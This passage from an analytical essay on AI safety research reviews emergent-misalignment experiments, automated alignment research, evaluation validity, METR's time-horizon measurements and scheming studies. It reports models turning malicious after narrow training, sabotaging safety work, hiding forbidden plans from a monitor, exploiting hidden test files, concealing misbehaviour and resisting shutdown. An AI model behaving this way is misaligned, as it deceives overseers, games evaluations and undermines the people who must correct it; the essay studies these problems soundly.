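A sceptic can reply that capabilities researchers absorbed the method because it was always close to their own work. The preference formula came from statistics and the learning algorithm from mainstream machine learning, and a company trying to fix a rambling chatbot would probably have combined them before long. In 2023 Stanford researchers simplified the procedure further with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, and an engineer can now run preference training without reading anything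 about AI safety.

The two readings are compatible. Safety researchers contributed something valuable but didn't keep control of it. Abbott wouldn't necessarily count this as a defeat, since English solicitors handed conveyancing to clerks and remained solicitors because they still held the legal knowledge behind the clerks' procedures. For safety researchers, the comparable knowledge would be understanding what a model learns from its training beyond the examples it sees.

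That understanding matters because preference training still fails in subtle ways. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, the alignment researcher sees today's useful chatbots as a success for existing methods but thinks more capable systems will need to be far more reliable. His team found that Claude, Anthropic's model, had a bias that presumably nobody trained it to have. When asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

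### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues published an experiment that showed how little anyone could predict about the effects of training a model. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also lied, gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

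Their controls, which Evans describes in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, helped to isolate the cause. When the team trained the model on the same requests with secure code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class, although the model was still learning to write the flaws. The misalignment therefore seemed to depend on what the answer implied about whoever was giving it, because it is nasty to slip a flaw into a beginner's program but not to supply one to a teacher.

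Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. His team also ran a small survey that asked people to guess the outcome without telling them it was surprising, and the respondents did not expect it. He doesn't say how many people took part or who they were, so the survey is weak evidence about experts in general. Still, alignment researchers had been training models on examples of good behaviour for years, and it seems none of them had a principle that implied this result.

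Other researchers quickly found the effect elsewhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each made it broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own answers instead of giving it bad answers to copy.

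The finding has also held up on later models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes models trained on medical, financial and sports data, each of which then gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its training subject. Between 27 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies considerably between questions. Evans says that weaker models showed much less of it after training on insecure code. He suspects that they didn't understand why the code was bad.

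These experiments used training data that no sensible developer would choose. By Evans's account, Anthropic tried something closer to normal practice and trained a Claude model on programming tasks that it could sometimes pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to programming, and when researchers used it on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work. Wang and colleagues got a milder result from a similar experiment. Their cheating model scored zero on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

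A capabilities researcher who calls a model's altering of its tests an ordinary product fault assumes that the problem won't spread to the model's other behaviour. The experiments give a safety researcher specific grounds to disagree, and to ask what else the model learned while it was learning to cheat. Few other results in the field show so clearly how general knowledge can change the diagnosis of a familiar problem.

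### An explanation and its remedy

OpenAI's researchers proposed an explanation based on the characters a model learns to imitate while learning to predict text, including villains and cynics. Training on insecure code could teach the model one narrow bad habit, or it could make a character who would write such code more prominent. Both changes improve the model's predictions equally well, but the second also brings out the character's other behavior. Evans similarly argues that an assistant that is malicious when writing Python but good in every other way would have a very odd personality, which the model has probably never read about.

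Wang and colleagues looked for these characters by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training. They found a feature that responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the reasoning models wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona". The sparse autoencoder did better here than in the comparisons with linear probes, perhaps because the change was large and the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for. They describe the case as relatively straightforward.

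The misalignment was surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues gave the model trained on insecure code 35 short rounds of training on secure code, with four examples in each, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5 per cent. Preventing misalignment may be harder. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on four models whose initial training included different mixtures of text about AI. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after training on narrow bad data.

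The easy remedy also worked less completely than it first appeared to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the usual tests, but they gave misaligned answers again when a question contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

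Diluting the bad data had the same effect. Even when 90 per cent of GPT-4o's additional training examples were insecure code and 10 per cent were harmless conversation, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 25 per cent with the Python cue. In another experiment the team mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

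Dubiński and colleagues also found that the security-class control in the original paper was less reliable than it had seemed, since GPT-4.1 became misaligned after that training if the questions resembled the training requests. The remedies did make misalignment rarer, even when the cue was present. The result applies more clearly to OpenAI's health advice than to its secure code, because the secure code corrected the model in the same setting where it had gone wrong. But a company that retrained its cheating model on pleasant conversations and then ran the standard tests could easily and mistakenly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

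### Whether the theory predicts anything

An explanation devised after a surprising result is weak evidence until it predicts something new, and the persona explanation has passed some tests of this kind. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose internals are public. By strengthening single features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in previously well-behaved models. They also searched a million web documents for text related to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, much as the explanation would suggest.

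Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a harder test. They asked whether someone could predict, from the training data alone, which kinds of misbehaviour training on it would increase. Their questions covered 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure. The best AI models did badly when asked directly. Their chance of ranking a case where a failure emerged above one where it didn't was between 48 and 65 per cent, on the same measure that DeepMind's team used for its detectors.

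Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster around the idea that broad misalignment comes from a broadly bad persona. An AI system read the data and estimated how strongly the data pushed towards each kind of failure. The forecaster relied mainly on the highest of these estimates, even when predicting a different failure. It ranked 80 per cent of the pairs correctly, for models more capable than any it had learned from and data it had never seen. Removing the examples it flagged in a real training set improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

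This is modest success for a general theory, but much more than the field had in February 2025. Researchers can now say something useful about a model that nobody has trained yet, which was the first of the five tests. They are still amending the theory, however. The original account of personas gave no reason to expect a model that turns malicious when the sea is mentioned, so Dubiński and colleagues had to add that a model can learn different personas for different situations. The theory is young, since it needed this addition within about a year, but medicine's theories were once no better.

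### AI systems as alignment researchers

Safety researchers may not keep the work of finding a treatment, even if the theory improves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an AI agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with very little human help. Around the same time, Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

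*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the most detailed experiment, which was part of a research programme at Anthropic. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. The copies shared their results on a forum. They couldn't see the test questions, use a stronger model's answers as training data, or submit a method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

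The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test would have closed half of its gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average does. If a method closed 50 per cent of the gap on one test and 2 per cent on another, the geometric mean would be √(0.5 × 0.02), or 10 per cent, while an ordinary average would be 26 per cent. A method that made no improvement on one of the tests would score zero.

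Claude found methods that worked for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The leading methods also improved results on another test that was hidden from Claude, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the experimenters then implemented. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and it took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

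Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers got one attempt and never saw a result, while Claude's figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, which includes some luck. The scoring rule probably widened the gap. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. Someone working without feedback can easily miss one test out of four and score zero, whereas Claude would have seen the zero and fixed the problem. Chen and colleagues add that people at leading AI companies, given more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

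Anthropic repeats the warning in its public summary, but also gives prominence to a more flattering comparison. It reports that, on deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. The human figure is the average for six people's proposals, while Claude's is the average for several runs in which it could keep trying. In one of those runs, it made more than 150 attempts and finished at 82 per cent. Anthropic also reports in the summary that Claude's best method was 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. An earlier version of the paper, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract did not mention that the human ideas were "one-shot".

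The experimenters also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which Claude chose its own direction. Every run began with a survey of papers by human researchers, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude can do without them. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of Claude's methods built on one published technique. In a single trial, removing the survey cut the share closed from 29 to 21 per cent. Claude seems to have been very good at developing the field's existing ideas.

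In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Chen and colleagues contrast with the over 1.4 million human comparisons used for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. The difference is less significant than it looks, because the early version had already received some alignment training and Sonnet dealt only with ten failures that the audit was known to measure, while a released model has to handle everything its users might try.

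### What automation leaves to people

Abbott warned that routine work invites delegation to somebody cheaper, and treating a well-defined failure now looks routine. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while running Claude cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models. They also published their software, which a capabilities team could run over a weekend to make a model less sycophantic, without consulting a safety researcher.

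They propose that people should choose or build the tests, AI systems should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods. This resembles nurse prescribing under a written protocol, and it would suit safety researchers if they wrote the protocol. But the arrangement doesn't reserve that job for them, and a product manager can also draw up a list of ten failures.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a better argument for human safety researchers in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what a correct answer is, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably differ. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy. They argue that alignment has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research,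 because a capabilities researcher can directly measure what she is trying to improve. An alignment researcher can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so she has to rely on substitutes for that test and judge how much their results mean.

If this is right, safety researchers differ from their colleagues in their knowledge of what Abbott calls inference, rather than treatment. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, for example, anyone could have run the retraining, and it would have looked successful on the standard tests. Only people who doubted those tests would have thought to ask about fishing trips.

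The argument is also uncomfortable for human experts, because Bowkis and colleagues say that people's judgement on many of these tasks is systematically flawed. They add that AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Claude's conduct in the August experiment was a mild early sign of this problem. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them Claude reran the same method hoping to get a better score by luck, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts produced a method that the paper reports. However, the monitor was a copy of Claude, and Chen and colleagues admit that their agents weren't trying very hard to hide.

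People therefore still do part of the work of choosing the problem and judging the result. In the August experiment, people selected the ten failures and decided what the scores meant, while AI systems graded many of the answers and enforced the rules. Chen and colleagues suggest automating more of the choice of problem, with one system that predicts new kinds of failure and another that turns a few examples of bad behaviour into a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a later stage in which AI agents invent the research programmes and people evaluate the results, much as a funding body evaluates the work it funds. A funding body doesn't need to know more than the scientists it supports, because it controls the money. Inside an AI company, executives control the money, so safety researchers would still have to show that their judgement was worth asking for.

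## Studies of whether AI evaluations measure what they claim

In Anthropic's August experiment, Claude's best methods raised small models' scores on tests of deception, sycophancy and eight other failures. Higher scores show that the models became more honest only if the tests measure honesty. A test of deception might mostly reward a cautious tone, in which case a model could improve its score without telling the truth more often. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and evaluators face the same difficulty with a model's tendency to deceive.

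### What a science of evaluation would need

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies use benchmarks to decide whether to release a model and to advertise it afterwards. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks are poorly suited to these purposes, and describes what evaluators would need before they could call their work a science. They would need testable theories about models, and instruments that give consistent results that hold outside the test. They would also have to refine those instruments over years, whereas benchmark designers now expect a new test to become much less useful within months.

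Suppose evaluators give the model from the earlier example 100 coding tasks and count how often it alters the tests instead of fixing the code. If they count 12 cases on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, the measurement is reliable. But it isn't valid if the instructions are so unclear that an honest programmer would also have altered some of the tests. It will also predict little about real use if the model mainly cheats on jobs that last longer than any of the 100 tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, similarly warns that a benchmark can produce consistent scores while missing much of what it is supposed to cover.

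Weidinger and colleagues use thermometers to show how measurement and theory can improve together. Early thermometers disagreed with each other, so their makers had to find a more reliable liquid, and attempts to calibrate them helped scientists understand temperature better. In medicine, regulators collect reports of harm after a product's release. Reports in an American database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men, which earlier trials had not shown. AI evaluators had done little work of this kind when the paper was written. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

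Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks for language models were designed in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 specialists reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent relied entirely on whatever material was easy to get, and another 27 per cent did so in part. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

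Evaluations built from easily available material can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers, which are often difficult for language models.

Benchmarks for alignment made up about 8 per cent of the sample, and they often targeted properties such as harmlessness that have no agreed definition. Casper and Mindermann warned about the same unsettled vocabulary in their glossary. Unclear definitions matter more in a test than in a list of research priorities, because two evaluators with different ideas of harmlessness can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

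The percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers reviewed by two specialists, the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *EvalSafetyGap* also points out that a reported difference between models can be real even when statistical tests are missing. The review covers published benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence about the private tests that companies and institutes run before a release.

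### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, probably produces the best-known measurement in AI safety. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. An executive can learn very little from a score of 60 per cent on a coding test, but most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in an hour. The paper therefore measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a person would need, not the time the model takes.

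METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. Each model usually attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

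The next step is to fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t. METR uses a logistic curve, which one can write as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the right-hand side is zero and p is 0.5. The number β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80 per cent chance of success.

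On its original set of tasks, METR (2026) lists a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. At the 80 per cent point the log-odds of success are ln 4, or 1.39, and log₂(289/27) is 3.42, so β is about 0.405. For a one-hour task, log₂(289/60) is 2.27, and multiplying by β gives 0.92. That corresponds to a success rate of about 71 per cent, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours would be expected to fail almost three in ten tasks that take a person one hour.

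These failures aren't spread evenly over the tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed on another third. A manager who reads "50 per cent" as a coin toss might rerun the model after a failure, which would be useless for many tasks.

METR replaced the original set in January 2026 with a larger one of 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon on the new set of about 4.9 hours at 50 per cent success and 49 minutes at 80 per cent. The same calculation puts its success rate on a one-hour task at about 77 per cent. Opus 4.5's results on the two sets are reasonably close, but the change affected some other models more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, and that of one version of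 GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time for horizons after 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

The graph of these horizons has had far more influence than most safety research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes forecasters at the AI Futures Project calling the graph the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable systems. Campaigners for slower AI development have used it too. If success means getting others to defer to your work, METR has succeeded where many safety researchers haven't. But bankers also relied on shared risk models that turned out to be wrong, so the graph's popularity is poor evidence that it measures what people think it does.

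### What the horizon measures

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from only a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, drops that assumption. Accounting for the people who failed a task raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because a task that half the experts fail is harder than the times of those who succeeded suggest. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

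The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense if the errors affect all tasks in about the same way. If every task really took people twice as long as METR thinks, the horizon would grow from two hours to eight between one model and its successor, instead of from one hour to four. Either way, it doubles twice. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR found stronger people for its harder tasks, a difference that would distort the trend as well.

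The same proportional increase in time horizon may also reflect different amounts of improvement at different points on the graph. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems using item-response theory, methods that psychologists and educational testers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people who answer them. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one could therefore take much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

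Their estimates predicted performance on unfamiliar tasks better than a strengthened version of METR's method did, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it matters little for recent models. They also found that METR's figures, when put on the same scale, almost exactly match a simple score for general ability on the tasks. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of which models are better and how steadily they improve, even where its units of hours and minutes are misleading.

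Nobody has a good explanation of why AI models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's logistic curve with a different curve on a collection of mathematical programming problems, and finds that the two rank the models in much the same way. It describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that does not show how a model's reasoning breaks down. An agent might fail long tasks because it risks a mistake at every step, or because long tasks more often require something it cannot do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another analysis of METR's data, claims that repeated runs can identify the risk of failure within a task but the curves cannot. Knowing why agents fail would affect the choice of remedy, since checking a model's work at each step would help much more with occasional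 mistakes than with a missing ability.

The relationship also weakens outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that other researchers found that human time predicts little about AI success across a wide range of economically useful tasks. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. It also compares its human times to those of a new employee or contractor, who would be slower than someone who knows the project.

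Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more ambitious claim that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradicts METR's graph. He says that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success on its own internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from the graph would predict. This tests prediction more directly than another analysis of the same 228 tasks, and it is a good reason not to treat a METR horizon as an estimate of what a model can do in an office. But company staff may give a better model harder and vaguer work, which would keep its success rate down even as it improved. Naam's evidence also counts more against forecasts that extend the graph to jobs lasting months than against METR's claim about its own tasks.

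### When the tasks run out

METR was running short of suitable tasks by 2026. Its larger set included 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Long tasks are expensive to time because people must be paid for days of work and may still fail. After adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

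In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model found hidden code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
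|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The interval for the middle figure extends to more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

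How to score a cheating attempt depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Copying an answer from a hidden file should count as a failure if the test is whether the model can do honest engineering work, but as an alarming success if the test is whether it can get into systems it isn't supposed to enter. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits the first kind of test, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. When models cheat this often, a single score cannot measure both what they can do and what they tend to do.

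METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In Abbott's terms, this was inference, because no rule could produce that conclusion from the figures of 11, 71 and 270 hours. Outsiders would find the judgement difficult to check, since it depended partly on how METR's staff assessed evidence from OpenAI.

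METR published a new version of its time horizon graph in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relying on a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

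That last result is good news for human evaluators after Claude's success at finding alignment treatments, a task where it could see a score and try again. It fits the argument of Bowkis and colleagues that fuzzy tasks will be harder to automate. But METR's staff were judging work that competes with their own, and they may have judged it harshly. The result also covers only models from one autumn, and AI systems have already overtaken people at several tasks that once seemed to need judgement.

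### Who finds the mistakes

Developers of capable models sometimes correct the tests used to evaluate those models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with tests that decide whether a model has fixed the code. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having software developers screen an earlier set for bad problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that would reject correct answers. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, in 2026.

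The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems the auditors chose, which were ones that models kept failing and where faulty tests were most likely to turn up. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark. When the best models score above 80 per cent, faults on that scale make the remaining differences between them almost meaningless. Experts had also missed these faults in a careful screening, which should worry anybody who relies on a newer test that fewer people have examined.

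These facts are consistent with a discipline that is working, though they could also be taken as proof that AI evaluation is unsound. Weidinger and colleagues expect measurement to improve through repeated correction, and a field in which nobody found mistakes would be more worrying. METR has also corrected its own work. When it enlarged its set of tasks, it changed 53 of the old ones and removed 15, often because a description was confusing or a model could easily exploit the scoring. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published horizons. It also released the data that Nguyen, Fithian and ErnestScribbler used to criticise its methods.

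Corrections help less if they come after people have acted on the wrong number. SWE-bench Verified had been a standard measure of coding ability for about 18 months before the audit. A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may have only a few weeks, and METR says that a time-horizon evaluation alone takes at least one or two weeks. Public coding benchmarks also get far more scrutiny than private safety tests, because thousands of engineers have a professional interest in the scores. The discipline therefore works best on public coding benchmarks, the area where safety researchers contribute least.

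The corrections also show how easily other people can do this work. OpenAI's audit required knowledge of software, and Nguyen and Fithian are statisticians who applied a standard method from educational testing. ErnestScribbler devised the analysis together with an AI system, which wrote nearly all the code. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is "a social science measurement challenge", and want the field to borrow methods from the social sciences and include more kinds of people in debates about what to measure. Abbott would call this a reduction. Evaluation also seems open to people with general skills, much like the citation research that Jappe and colleagues examined.

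This openness to statisticians probably makes evaluations better, but it also means that skill in measurement gives safety researchers little exclusive claim to the work. Their special contribution would have to be knowing what to measure, such as which behaviours would be early signs of danger and how a model might get round a test. METR's reviewers need that kind of knowledge as well as statistics when they check Sol's attempts for cheating.

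### Whether safety scores measure capability

Safety researchers' claim to separate expertise also depends on safety not improving automatically as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

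Suppose, for example, that a benchmark for honesty asks questions about common misconceptions, such as whether people use only a tenth of their brains. A model that knows more will give more true answers, even if it is no less willing to deceive its users. The benchmark therefore measures knowledge as well as honesty. The paper proposes that AI safety should consist of research goals that researchers can separate empirically from general improvements in capability.

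That rule is strict and would exclude some useful work. Driving skill prevents some accidents, for example, so a driving test should still include steering. A correlation across models also can't show that capability alone produced the safety scores, since the companies with the most computing power may also have spent the most on safety training. But if scores on a benchmark rise with every larger model, whatever the safety team does, a good score is not evidence that the safety team is needed.

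The models in that analysis are now old, and its correlations may not hold for today's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol is one reason to doubt that safety generally improves with capability. METR judged it close to the best models of its time in ability, and it had the highest detected rate of cheating. One model can't establish a trend, and METR notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. Still, the case suggests that a measure of cheating can get worse while measures of ability get better, which is the kind of separation safety researchers need to show. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two older checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. The first is whether a test agrees with other tests of the same property, and the second is whether it differs from tests of other properties. A safety benchmark that passed the second check would be much harder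 to dismiss as a test of general ability.

### Scheming models and signing apes

The most contested evaluations try to infer a model's aims from its behaviour. Researchers say a model is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on scheming, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which itself evaluates models.

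In one of the ape studies, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for an unfamiliar animal, or just noticed some water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but after studying video recordings he concluded in 1979 that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

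Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of the ape researchers, who they say were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. A transcript in which a model appears to plot against its developers may reflect a leading prompt or a story from its training data. The critics leave open whether models can scheme, but they want researchers to rule out simpler explanations before attributing a hidden aim to a model.

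Gemini stopped resisting shutdown when it was given a clearer instruction, which is a good example in these studies' favour. An evaluator who read only the first transcript would have misdiagnosed the problem and might have recommended an expensive treatment.

Defenders of the research have some good answers. Researchers can give a model the same problem a thousand times and change one sentence of the instructions, whereas nobody could run Nim's childhood again with different teachers. They can also read the model's written reasoning and alter its internal activity. The experiments on emergent misalignment used controls of this kind. A single case can also matter more in safety than in linguistics. One anecdote about a chimpanzee's signing can't establish that chimpanzees have grammar, but one real attempt by a model to disable its monitoring shows that this can happen. A company may need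 to guard against it before anyone knows how common it is or what caused it.

METR found that Sol had some openly undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It called this reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these faults, it would probably also catch more serious ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Models may also notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

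Each of METR's inferences is sensible, but together they leave it unclear what result would show that a model was safe, since both good and bad behaviour are compatible with a hidden danger. A capabilities researcher could fairly ask what evidence would change the evaluator's mind. METR answers that the usual tests before release cannot distinguish better conduct from better concealment, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so. With that access, they could at least make a prediction that could prove wrong. For example, if a model had really improved, records of its everyday work inside the company should show fewer attempts to get round its restrictions, including where it had no reason to think anyone was watching.

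## Safety cases and the step from test results to a decision

METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol was hard for outsiders to check. A company's decision to release a model is also hard to check if nobody sets out the reasoning behind it. AI safety researchers increasingly want developers to write that reasoning down as a safety case.

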